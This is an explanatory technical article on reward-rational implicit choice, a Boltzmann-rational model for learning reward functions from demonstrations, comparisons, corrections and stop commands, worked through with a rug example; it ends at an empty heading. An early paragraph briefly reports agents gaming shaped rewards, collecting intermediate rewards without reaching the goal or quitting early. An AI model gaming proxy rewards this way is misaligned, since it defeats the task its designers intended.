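# Reward-rational implicit choice: one model for many kinds of human feedback

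## The model and what it is for

Reward-rational choice is a model of human feedback for machines that learn what a person wants. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, whether the person shows a robot how to do a task, prefers one of its two attempts, pushes its arm aside or switches it off. Under the model, the person picks better options more often than worse ones but doesn't always pick the best, and a machine using the model can infer from the choice what the person values. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave the model its name and general form. Most of the mathematics is much older and comes from psychology, economics and the rating of chess players.

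### Why learn a reward function from people

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It needs a reward function, a rule that gives each course of behaviour a number for how good the person considers it. A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, described as a sequence of states and actions. Researchers study how to learn the reward function from human feedback because designers cannot simply write down the right one.

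People usually can't specify a reward exactly. A driver cares about several things at once, and Abbeel and Ng pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) how hard it is to state exactly how to trade them off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bare signal of success is often too rare to learn from, so designers add rewards for things that usually go along with success, and the system then pursues those things for their own sake. In the survey's examples, some agents collected intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Despite better algorithms, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still calls reward design a fundamental challenge.

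The alternative is to infer the reward function from behaviour, a problem Stuart Russell stated in 1998: given an agent's behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment, find the reward function that the agent is optimising. He and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for this "inverse reinforcement learning" in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, on the assumption that the observed behaviour was optimal. Jeon and colleagues accept more kinds of evidence. They treat a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer meant, and a row of shoes by the door as evidence of people's preferences, since somebody took the trouble to line them up.

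All of this depends on a reasonably good model of the person. Jeon and colleagues concede that if the model is wrong, the learner may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### Options, grounding and noise

Applying the model requires a choice set, the options the person chose from. The set is explicit if the person saw the options, as when a robot shows two trajectories and asks which is better. It is implicit if the options are only an assumption about what the person could have done. For example, someone demonstrating a task never sees a list of all possible demonstrations, but the learner can treat the demonstration as a choice among them. Implicit sets let the model cover feedback other than answers to questions, but nobody observes these sets, so the learner may have the wrong one.

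A reward function scores only trajectories, but many options, such as the instruction "Do not go over the water", are not trajectories. The grounding function ψ therefore maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. When the options are two recorded trajectories, ψ maps each one to itself. It maps a press of the off switch to the trajectory in which the robot stops and stays where it is.

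The last ingredient is the rationality coefficient, beta, which sets how reliably the person picks better options. With these in hand, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from choice set C is

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

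Here ξ is a trajectory, and the expectation averages the reward over the trajectories to which the option maps. People who choose by this formula are called Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose distribution has the same form. The numerator grows exponentially with the option's reward, and the denominator sums the same quantity over the whole choice set, so an option's probability depends on what else was available. When beta is zero, every option is equally likely. As beta grows, the probability concentrates on the best option. Only differences in reward matter, so adding ten to every option's reward changes nothing. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a choice by exp(beta), about 2.7 when beta is 1.

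The learner starts with prior probabilities P(r) over the reward functions it considers possible and updates them by Bayes' rule once it sees the choice:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) \, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', \mathcal{C}) \, P(r')}$$

The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities after the feedback. It is often hard to compute, because one sum runs over every option and the other over every reward function. Researchers therefore approximate it, or find only the single reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

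### The rug example

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their survey with a robot crossing a grid that has a rug in it. A smaller version has just three trajectories: the robot goes across the rug, goes around it, or stands still. The learner considers two reward functions. If the rug does not matter to the person, going across is worth 3, because it is the short way. If the rug does matter, going across is worth -1. Going around is worth 2 and standing still 0 in both cases. Beta is 1, and the learner starts with even odds on the two hypotheses. For a person choosing among all three trajectories, the formula gives these probabilities:

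| Trajectory | Reward if the rug does not matter | Reward if the rug matters | Chance of being chosen if it does not matter | Chance of being chosen if it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | 3 | -1 | 0.705 | 0.042 |
| Around | 2 | 2 | 0.259 | 0.844 |
| Still | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.114 |

Suppose the person goes around the rug. The probability of this choice is 0.844 if the rug matters and 0.259 if it does not, so the probability that the rug matters rises from 0.5 to 0.844 / (0.844 + 0.259), or about 0.76. If the person had gone across it, the learner would assign a probability of 0.94 to the rug not mattering.

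Oddly, standing still takes the probability that the rug matters to 0.76, just as going around does. Neither trajectory's reward depends on whether the rug matters, so the numerators cancel and all the evidence comes from the denominator. The learner updates because the person did not take the short way.

The robot also needs a rule for acting on its posterior. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proved, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the policy (the rule for picking actions) with the lowest expected loss is the one that is best for the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the rug does not matter, crossing it is worth 4p - 1 on average, while going around is always worth 2, so the robot should cross only if p is above three quarters. At even odds it goes around, and it switches to crossing only after evidence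 as strong as seeing the person walk across. Regret, the true reward lost by acting on a wrong inference, is 3 for crossing a rug that matters and 1 for avoiding a rug that does not.

### When the person never errs

Let beta go to infinity and the person always picks an option with the highest reward. The feedback then stops being a matter of degree. The choice of c becomes a set of inequalities,

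$$r(\psi(c)) \ge r(\psi(c')) \quad \text{for every } c' \in \mathcal{C},$$

and the learner discards any reward function that breaks one of them. If the person in the rug example goes around, the hypothesis that the rug does not matter needs 2 to be at least 3, so it is gone after one observation.

Much early work on reward learning used inequalities of this kind, which are convenient to compute with but handle imperfect people badly. If the person stands still, the learner rules out both hypotheses, because going around is better than standing still under either. With a beta of 1, the same observation was only unlikely, so it ruled out neither.

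The inequalities are also too lenient, because a reward function that gives every trajectory zero satisfies all of them whatever the person does. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out this problem for inverse reinforcement learning in general. The probabilistic version handles it better. An all-zero reward function gives each of the three rug trajectories a probability of one third, so a demonstration of going around does not rule it out, but makes it less probable relative to a hypothesis that gave that choice 0.844.

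### Where the parts come from

In 1928 Ernst Zermelo, working on chess, gave each player a positive strength and set the probability that player i beats player j to i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it is now named after them. If each strength is the exponential of beta times reward, the formula is the same as the choice formula above for a set of two options.

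Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect more than twenty ways to derive the Bradley-Terry model in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, from axioms about odds to the playground game of conkers. This variety explains the model's popularity better than it supports the model as an account of human psychology. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth also note that the rival Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, usually fits data about as well.

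R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, extended the idea to sets of any size in 1959. Under his choice axiom, the chance of picking an option from a large set equals the chance of picking anything in a smaller set that contains the option, times the chance of picking the option when only the smaller set is offered. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is on offer. If the rug does not matter, a person picks across over around at odds of 2.7 to 1 whether or not standing still is possible. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, restate Luce's theorem that if both options in every pair have some chance of being picked, the axiom holds exactly when the choice probabilities have the exponential form.

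Their title comes from Luce, who in 1977 thought the axiom's greatest strength might be as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". The phrase concerns how consistent random choice should look, and whether people choose that way is a separate empirical question. The rule spread regardless. It is equivalent to the multinomial logit model of economics, and neuroscientists fit it to data under the name softmax, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) recount in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*.

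Reward learning adopted the exponential form in two versions, and the difference between them still matters. Ramachandran and Amir applied it to single actions. In each state, the expert picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of a confidence parameter times the action's Q-value, which is the expected total reward if the expert takes that action and acts optimally afterward. The confidence parameter is the same as beta. They put a prior over reward functions and computed a posterior, as reward-rational choice later did.

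Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole paths instead. They looked for a distribution over paths whose average features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, match those of the observed paths. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, the most spread out, reasoning that any other would build in preferences that the data do not support. The result is the exponential formula over paths, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

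To show the difference, they use three equally good routes from A to B, where the first fork separates one route from a road that later splits into the other two. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others, only because of where the forks are. They tried both models on about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, holding back 7,403 trips for testing. The path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The gain over the action model is statistically significant but small.

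Jeon and colleagues score whole trajectories by default and put the version that scores individual actions in a footnote. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also uses reward-rational choice as its model of feedback, but it treats a demonstration as a series of separate action choices, scored by Q-values.

### What the 2020 paper added

By 2020 researchers had the exponential formula and the Bayesian update and had applied them to demonstrations and comparisons, but they had no way to treat a press of the off switch, a spoken instruction or a word of praise in the same way. Jeon and colleagues provided one by making the choice set and the grounding function explicit parts of the model. Once a user has specified both, the formula applies without change. They wrote out both for nine kinds of feedback from earlier work.

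*Reward-rational implicit choice* (2020) had to modify the original methods for rewards and punishments and for evidence in the state of the world, and it states that the model will not cover every kind of feedback. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) credits the 2020 paper with a mathematical theory for combining types of feedback, but takes a different approach, treating feedback as orderings of behaviour.

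The paper also offers a justification for the exponential. Herbert Simon had proposed that people satisfice, which is to say that they accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Jeon and colleagues express this as a person whose reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, so they pick the one with maximum entropy. In symbols, for a finite choice set and with p(c) for the probability of option c, the problem is

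$$\max_p \; -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c} p(c)\, r(\psi(c)) = \max_{c} r(\psi(c)) - \varepsilon, \quad \sum_c p(c) = 1.$$

Attach a multiplier β to the reward constraint and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives

$$-\log p(c) - 1 - \mu + \beta\, r(\psi(c)) = 0,$$

so p(c) is proportional to exp(β r(ψ(c))). This is the choice formula, and the rationality coefficient turns out to be the multiplier on the shortfall. Average reward rises steadily with beta, so for a given reward function and choice set each ε corresponds to exactly one beta. No shortfall means infinite beta. A shortfall equal to the gap between the best option and the plain average means a beta of zero, and anything larger means a negative beta, a person who leans towards the bad options.

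The rug example shows how much the result depends on the entropy step. If the rug does not matter, a beta of 1 gives an average shortfall of about 0.36. A person who goes around 36% of the time and otherwise crosses has the same shortfall, as does one who crosses 88% of the time and otherwise stands still. The entropy step gives the pattern in the table above because that pattern assumes the least beyond the average. This is a reasonable default for a learner that knows only the average, but it is not evidence that people's errors follow that pattern.

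Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. The equivalence holds for satisficing as the paper defines it, in terms of an average shortfall, but that is looser than Simon's definition, in which a satisficer accepts any option that meets a threshold. In the rug example, someone content with anything worth 2 or more would never stand still, while the formula gives standing still a 3.5% chance.

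A smaller problem is that the derivation fixes ε for one reward function, while the Bayesian update holds beta constant across all of them. A beta of 1 means a shortfall of 0.36 if the rug does not matter and 0.35 if it does, which is close enough here. If the reward functions differed more in scale, the same beta could mean very different shortfalls, and the derivation gives no reason to hold beta fixed rather than ε.

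### Putting the model to use

The first step in applying the model to a new signal is to specify the options, because the denominator of the formula is a sum over them. The next step is to ground them, since an option without a trajectory has no reward. The options are then worth checking against what the person could really have done before beta is set, since beta has meaning only relative to the units of reward. If there are several signals, the learner combines their likelihoods, and each kind of feedback may need its own beta.

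The last step is to test the result against how people behave, and the choice sets for this test need to be chosen carefully. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that for some collections of choice sets, Luce's rule fits any data if the values of the options are free to vary. This happens, for example, if people choose between "across" and "around", and separately between "around" and "still". The rule can fail only if the choice sets overlap in a loop, as they do when the same people also choose between "across" and "still".

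## Comparisons and demonstrations

The model is simplest to apply when the options are already trajectories, because the grounding function then maps each option to itself. Apart from beta, only the choice set must be specified. For a comparison, it contains two trajectories, and for a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. Most of the difficulty comes from the size of the choice set for demonstrations.

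### Comparisons

Suppose a person sees trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂ and prefers ξ₁. Give each trajectory a strength, as Zermelo did for chess players, with s₁ = exp(β r(ξ₁)) and s₂ = exp(β r(ξ₂)). With only two options, the choice formula becomes

$$P(\xi_1 \mid r) = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)]\right)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again. With beta at 1, the person picks the better trajectory 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if its reward is higher by 3.

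What an answer teaches is easiest to see with a linear reward function, r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ). Here φ(ξ) lists measured features of the trajectory, such as the number of steps on the rug, and w lists the unknown weights. If the person never errs, preferring ξ₁ means that

$$w \cdot \left(\phi(\xi_1) - \phi(\xi_2)\right) \ge 0.$$

Each candidate reward function is a point w, and the points where the two trajectories tie form a flat surface through the origin. The answer rules out the half of the space on one side of that surface. Another comparison with different features cuts what remains. A finite beta makes the cut gradual, so weights far on the wrong side lose most of their probability and weights close to the surface lose little.

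Jeon and colleagues illustrate comparisons with a grid that has three features: avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. The person chooses between a path over the rug and a path beside it. Choosing the path beside the rug rules out every reward function under which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the value of reaching the goal, because both paths end there.

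In the rug example, the person chooses between a path across the rug and a path around it. The chance of choosing the path around is 0.269 if the rug does not matter and 0.953 if it does. Seeing that choice raises the probability that the rug matters from a prior of 0.50 to 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.269), or 0.78.

Language models learn from human preferences through this same formula. A rater reads two answers to a prompt and picks one, so the two answers are the choice set, and each answer is a trajectory whose actions are words. Developers fit a neural network that scores answers so that the rater's picks are as probable as possible, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* traces this approach from Bradley and Terry, through preference learning for simulated robots, to the tuning of chat systems.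 Some newer methods train the language model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward function. Demonstrations usually enter at an earlier stage, where developers train the model to imitate them without treating them as evidence about a reward function.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration ξ_D uses the same formula with a longer denominator, a sum over the set Ξ of all possible trajectories:

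$$P(\xi_D \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}$$

In the rug example, Ξ contains three trajectories, and demonstrating the one that goes around the rug brought the probability that the rug matters to 0.76. That is slightly less than the 0.78 from the comparison, although the person rejected two alternatives instead of one.

The numerators cancel, so the odds that the rug matters are the ratio of the two denominators. For the comparison, this ratio is 27.47 to 7.76, or 3.5 to 1. Adding an option with the same reward under both hypotheses weakens the evidence, because it adds the same amount to both denominators. Standing still has reward 0 under both, so including it adds exp(0) = 1 to each denominator and lowers the ratio to 28.47 to 8.76, or 3.3 to 1.

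The rug example favors the comparison, however, because its two hypotheses differ only in the value of crossing the rug, which is what the comparison tests. A third hypothesis could be that the trip is not worth making, with going across worth -4, going around -1 and standing still 0. Going around is then worth 3 more than going across, just as it is if the rug matters, so no number of comparisons between those two trajectories could distinguish these two hypotheses. A single demonstration of going around can, because its probability is 0.84 if the rug matters and 0.27 if the trip is not worth making.

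A demonstration usually gives more information about the reward function than a comparison does. If the person never errs, it gives one inequality for every trajectory they passed over, and each inequality narrows the set of possible reward functions. In Jeon and colleagues' grid, the alternatives include paths that graze the rug and paths that stop short of the goal. The demonstration therefore rules out reward functions that favour a dirty rug or a missed goal, as well as those that favour walking on the rug.

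Jeon and colleagues also measured the difference in simulation. They used grids of 25 by 25 coloured cells, with a reward function linear in the colours, and let the learner ask for ten pieces of error-free feedback. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with planning on the true reward function, on grids the learner had not seen, and averaged it over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations narrowed the candidate reward functions quickly and then stalled. Comparisons were slower but identified the reward function more precisely in the end, which makes sense because each comparison can target whatever is still in doubt.

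Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, computed how much a learner could expect to gain from its best available question of each type in a simulated grid, with the same beta for all types. The learner gained more from demonstrations at high beta and more from comparisons at low beta. At low beta, a person chooses almost at random, and many options in a large choice set reveal little about the reward function. A well-chosen comparison leaves those options out.

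The rug example shows a small version of the effect. With beta at 1, the comparison gives an average of 0.41 bits of information over the person's possible choices, and the demonstration gives 0.39. One bit would be enough to identify the true hypothesis.

Demonstrations have other limits that a formula cannot fix. Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that demonstrations leave the reward undetermined in situations the demonstrator never enters. A learner can use comparisons to ask about those situations, but this takes more mental work from the person answering.

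### The sum over every trajectory

The denominator has two terms for a comparison, but for a demonstration it has one for every trajectory the robot could take. A robot that can make five moves at each of 20 steps has 5²⁰ trajectories, about 95 trillion, and a robot arm that moves continuously has infinitely many. The sum also depends on the reward function, so the learner has to recompute it for each candidate.

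If trajectories vary continuously, the sum is an integral, and most of its value often comes from the neighbourhood of the best trajectory ξ*. The Laplace approximation replaces the reward near ξ* with a parabola, for which the integral has an exact solution:

$$\int \exp(\beta\, r(\xi))\, d\xi \;\approx\; \exp(\beta\, r(\xi^*)) \left(\frac{2\pi}{\beta}\right)^{d/2} |{-H}|^{-1/2}$$

Here d is the number of dimensions of a trajectory and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward at ξ*. Dividing exp(β r(ξ_D)) by this expression gives the probability the learner assigns to the demonstration. This probability is high when the demonstration's reward is close to that of the best trajectory, with a correction for how sharply the reward drops around that trajectory.

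The method needs a planner that can find ξ* for every candidate reward function. A related method avoids this by fitting the parabola around the demonstration, which assumes that the demonstration is close to a peak. Both methods use only one peak. The nearest equivalent in the rug example is to keep only the largest term of each sum, 20.09 if the rug does not matter and 7.39 if it does. The demonstration of going around then gives 0.73 instead of 0.76.

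Importance sampling estimates the sum from a limited number M of trajectories. The learner draws them from a distribution q that it can sample from, and divides each term by the probability of drawing it:

$$\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_j))}{q(\xi_j)}, \qquad \xi_j \sim q$$

The division corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others, but it cannot correct for trajectories that are never drawn. Suppose the sampler in the rug example draws only going around and standing still. It then estimates both sums at 8.39, and the learner concludes that the demonstration is no evidence either way. The sampler has to draw the trajectories that a candidate reward function rates highly, including those that nobody demonstrated.

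Finn, Levine and Abbeel built a learner around this requirement in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016). It alternates between improving the reward function using the current samples and using reinforcement learning to train the sampler to produce varied trajectories with high reward under that function. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) explains that this is the right target because the best q is proportional to exp(β r(ξ)), the same distribution the model assumes for the demonstrator. The sampler therefore also serves as a policy that imitates the demonstrator.

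### Scoring one action at a time

When the number of states is manageable, a learner can avoid listing trajectories by scoring each action as the person takes it. It starts from the last step and works backwards, using what researchers call a soft Q-function:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s')\right], \qquad V_t(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{a} \exp(\beta\, Q_t(s,a))$$

Q is the value of taking action a in state s at time t, and the expectation averages over the states s′ that might follow. V is the value of being in a state before choosing an action. The soft Q-function allows for later mistakes by computing V from every available action, giving more weight to those with higher value, whereas an ordinary Q-function uses only the best action's value. The person then picks each action with probability exp(β[Q − V]), and a demonstration's likelihood is the product of these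 probabilities over its steps.

The rug example can be split into two decisions, first whether to set off and then which way to go. If the rug matters, the choice of route has a value of log(exp(-1) + exp(2)), or 2.05. The person therefore sets off with probability 0.886 and then goes around the rug with probability 0.953. The product is 0.844, the same as in the three-way choice.

Gleave and Toyer prove that the per-action model and the trajectory model agree whenever each action has only one possible outcome. Each Q contains the V of the next state, so when the learner multiplies the probabilities along a trajectory, every V except the first cancels. This leaves exp(β r(ξ)) divided by exp(β V₀), where V₀ is the value of the starting state. Therefore exp(β V₀) is the sum of exp(β r(ξ)) over all trajectories, which the learner computes in one backward pass.

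Soft values also fix the flaw that Ziebart and colleagues showed in the older action model with their example of three equally good routes. When beta is 1, a road that later splits into two of these routes has a soft value log 2 higher than a road that leads to only one. The person therefore takes the first road two thirds of the time and each route one third of the time. This doesn't show that real people treat near-duplicate routes as separate options.

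### When the person cannot choose the outcome

The two models differ once chance is involved. Ghosal and colleagues, including Anca Dragan, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, depart from it here. They argue that if the world is unpredictable, a person cannot select a complete trajectory in advance and can only choose an action, see what happens and choose again.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half of the time and otherwise ends in a state worth -100. If we keep the trajectory model and multiply each trajectory's exponential by the probability of the chance events along it, then, ignoring any discount for delay, the safe path gets a probability of two thirds, the successful shortcut one third and the failed shortcut almost nothing. No way of acting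 could produce these probabilities, because the shortcut fails as often as it succeeds.

The error also affects what a learner infers. Suppose a learner thinks the bad state is equally likely to be worth -100 or to be as good as the goal, and then sees someone take the shortcut and succeed. Under the trajectory model, the successful shortcut has a probability of one third if the state is a disaster and one quarter if it is harmless. The learner therefore raises its probability that the state is a disaster to 0.57, even though the person was willing to risk ending up there. Under the per-action model, the shortcut has an expected reward of -49.5 if the state is a disaster, compared with 1 for the safe path, so the learner concludes that the state is almost certainly harmless.

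Maximising entropy over whole trajectories counts randomness in the world as if it were randomness in the person's choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the result as a bonus for unpredictable surroundings, which can teach a robot to seek them out. Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy, removes the bonus by counting only the randomness in each action given what the person knows at that moment, and leads to the soft Q-function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the trajectory version, with an added term for random dynamics.

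Reward-rational choice can account for chance if the options are plans of action and the grounding function, instead of being the identity, maps each plan to the distribution of trajectories it would produce. In the shortcut example this gives the same answer as the per-action model, since there is only one decision to make. In longer tasks, a plan has to say what to do in every situation that might arise, and there are soon more plans than trajectories, so the per-action model is the better choice in practice.

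### Replacing the full set with observed behaviour

Jason Brown, Carl Henrik Ek and Robert Mullins object in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) that the choice set for a demonstration may be infinite, and that the usual remedies require assumptions of their own. Sampling is hard when the possible trajectories are a small, unknown part of a much larger space, just as photographs of real scenes are a small part of all possible arrangements of pixels. They also point out that a single choice cannot express a ranking or a demonstration of what to avoid.

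Their alternative works only with trajectories that the learner has in hand, from the person or from the robot's own attempts. It reads feedback as a partial ordering, a list of which trajectories are better than which others that need not rank every pair. For each trajectory τ that ranks above something, the likelihood is that of choosing τ from a set containing itself and everything below it:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau)) + \sum_{\tau' < \tau} \exp(\beta\, r(\tau'))}$$

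A preference between two trajectories is an ordering with one pair, so the formula reduces to the comparison above. A good demonstration ranks above everything the robot has done, and a bad one ranks below it. If the person also ranks the demonstrations against each other, those rankings are added to the list. The algorithm, LEOPARD, multiplies the likelihoods and fits a neural-network reward function to them. It then trains the robot on that function, adds the robot's new attempts to the pool and repeats. Metz and colleagues took a similar shortcut in 2025, treating demonstrations as preferred to random behaviour.

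Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that if the total negative log-likelihood falls below log 2, about 0.69, the learned reward function orders every ranked pair correctly. This guarantee helps only with consistent feedback, because a person who answers the same question both ways adds at least 2 log 2 to the loss, which is more than the bound allows.

The rug example shows the drawback of the substitution. If the robot has so far only stood still, a demonstration of going around is no evidence about the rug, since going around beats standing still by 2 under both hypotheses. Once the robot has also crossed the rug, the learner's probability is 0.76, the same as with the full set. If the robot then copies the demonstration and goes around once, that attempt is added to the denominator and the probability falls to 0.69. After ten such attempts it is 0.55. Importance weights would correct for this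 repetition, but the partial orderings don't have them.

The method still did well in simulation. The researchers tested it on four standard tasks, with 16 runs for each setting, using half preferences and half good demonstrations. They compared it with two other methods. The first learned a reward function from the demonstrations by the maximum-entropy method and then refined it on the preferences, which is common practice. The second was adversarial imitation, which trains a network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's, with an added preference term. The table gives the final true reward, with its standard error, and uses the best of several training settings for each of these two methods.

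| Task | Partial orderings | Maximum entropy, then preferences | Adversarial imitation with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 5650 ± 386 | 1540 ± 374 | 25 ± 226 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 2630 ± 322 | -766 ± 216 | 150 ± 131 |
| Lunar Lander | -140 ± 50 | -1720 ± 548 | -684 ± 32 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 ± 116 | 1 ± 163 | -172 ± 74 |

With demonstrations alone, the gap narrowed. LEOPARD still led on three tasks, for example by 5020 to 1790 on Half Cheetah, but on Cliff Walking it scored 580 against 849 for the maximum-entropy method. Brown, Ek and Mullins had already removed three of LEOPARD's 16 runs there as outliers for walking off the cliff too often, but none of the maximum-entropy runs.

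The LEOPARD results also give a rough comparison of demonstrations and preferences. Good demonstrations alone matched preferences alone on Half Cheetah and beat them on the other three tasks, most clearly on Cliff Walking, where preferences alone scored -252. However, the two kinds of feedback were not given in amounts that took equal effort, so these results are only weak evidence about which is the better use of a person's time.

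Two features of the design favour LEOPARD. The researchers chose an amount of feedback at which LEOPARD did moderately well, then ran the competing methods with the same amount. They also generated the feedback by computer. The simulated person chose between two trajectory fragments with exactly the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward function. The results are decent evidence that partial orderings are easier to optimise than a sum over all trajectories when people behave as the model assumes, but the experiments did not test whether people behave that way.

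## Corrections and stop commands

Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside or switches the robot off is reacting to something the robot is already doing. The person could have left the robot alone, so its planned trajectory, ξ_R, is always among the options. The user of the model has to decide what the other options were and which trajectory each one maps to.

### Grounding a push

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup along a planned path and the person shoves it at time t, so that it ends up Δq away from where it would have been. Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be every displacement the person could have caused at that moment, including none. A displacement at one instant is not a trajectory, so the grounding function has to build one. It picks the path closest to the original that goes through the pushed point and keeps the original start and end:

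$$\psi(\Delta q) = \xi_R + \arg\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_A^2 \quad \text{where} \quad \delta(0) = \delta(T) = 0 \;\text{ and }\; \delta(t) = \Delta q$$

Here δ is the shift at each point of the path, and the matrix A determines what "closest" means. Under ordinary distance, only the pushed point would move, leaving a spike in the path. Jeon and colleagues suggest building A from the differences between neighbouring points, so that a path counts as close to the original if its shift changes gradually from point to point.

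Suppose the middle point of a five-point path is pushed by 1 while the endpoints stay fixed. By symmetry, the second and fourth points shift by the same amount d. The sum of squared first differences is 2d² + 2(1 - d)², which is smallest at d = 0.5. The path therefore shifts by 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, which gives a sum of 1, compared with 2 for the spike 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Penalising second differences instead, a discrete form of acceleration, gives a rounder bend of 0, 0.67, 1, 0.67, 0. This reading of corrections is based on *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), which used an acceleration penalty.

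The choice of A affects what the robot learns as well as how it moves. If the person pushes the middle point down by 1 and the reward depends on the cup's total height over the five points, the push counts as choosing a path that is 2 lower in total under the first-difference grounding, but only 1 lower under the spike.

Because the endpoints are fixed, a person cannot use a push to express that the trip is not worth making. Suppose the robot in the rug example heads across the rug and the person pushes it so that its path bends around. Every push leaves the robot ending at the goal, so standing still is not an option. If the only alternatives are across and around, the probability that the rug matters is 0.78, as it was for the comparison. In Jeon and colleagues' grid, a correction gives much the same information as a demonstration, except that it gives none about the value of the goal.

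### Effort and the update rule

The 2017 model has a term that the general formula lacks. Pushing a robot is work, so Bajcsy and colleagues subtract a penalty for effort, which in trajectory terms is λ times the squared distance between the intended path ξ_H and the robot's path:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \propto \exp\left(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda \|\xi_H - \xi_R\|^2\right)$$

Here Φ(ξ) adds up the features along a path and θ holds the unknown weights. Reward-rational choice scores an option only by the robot trajectory it maps to, which does not include the person's effort. If lower is always better for the cup, then without an effort term a harder push is always more probable, and only the reach of the arm limits the sum over pushes. On the five-point path, a push of size x lowers the total height by 2x and adds an effort penalty of x², measured in squared differences. With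 a weight of w on lowering the cup and λ on effort, the probability of x is proportional to exp(2wx - λx²), a bell curve centred on w/λ, so a gentle push suggests a mild preference.

A robot arm has to do this inference while it moves, and the exact calculation is too slow. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the denominator with a Laplace expansion around the robot's current path, which leaves only that path's reward. The effort term does not depend on θ and drops out. With a bell-shaped prior around the starting weights, the best estimate is

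$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right)$$

The weights move in the direction of the difference in features between the path the person seems to want and the path the robot had planned. With α at 0.1, the push above would lower the weight on height by 0.2. The robot then replans the rest of the task with the new weights, and repeats this at every time step in which the person pushes.

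Some other methods update the robot's path directly without changing its reward function. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that learning a reward function lets the robot apply a correction to other situations. If a person pushes the robot closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table without being corrected there.

### What the studies of corrections found

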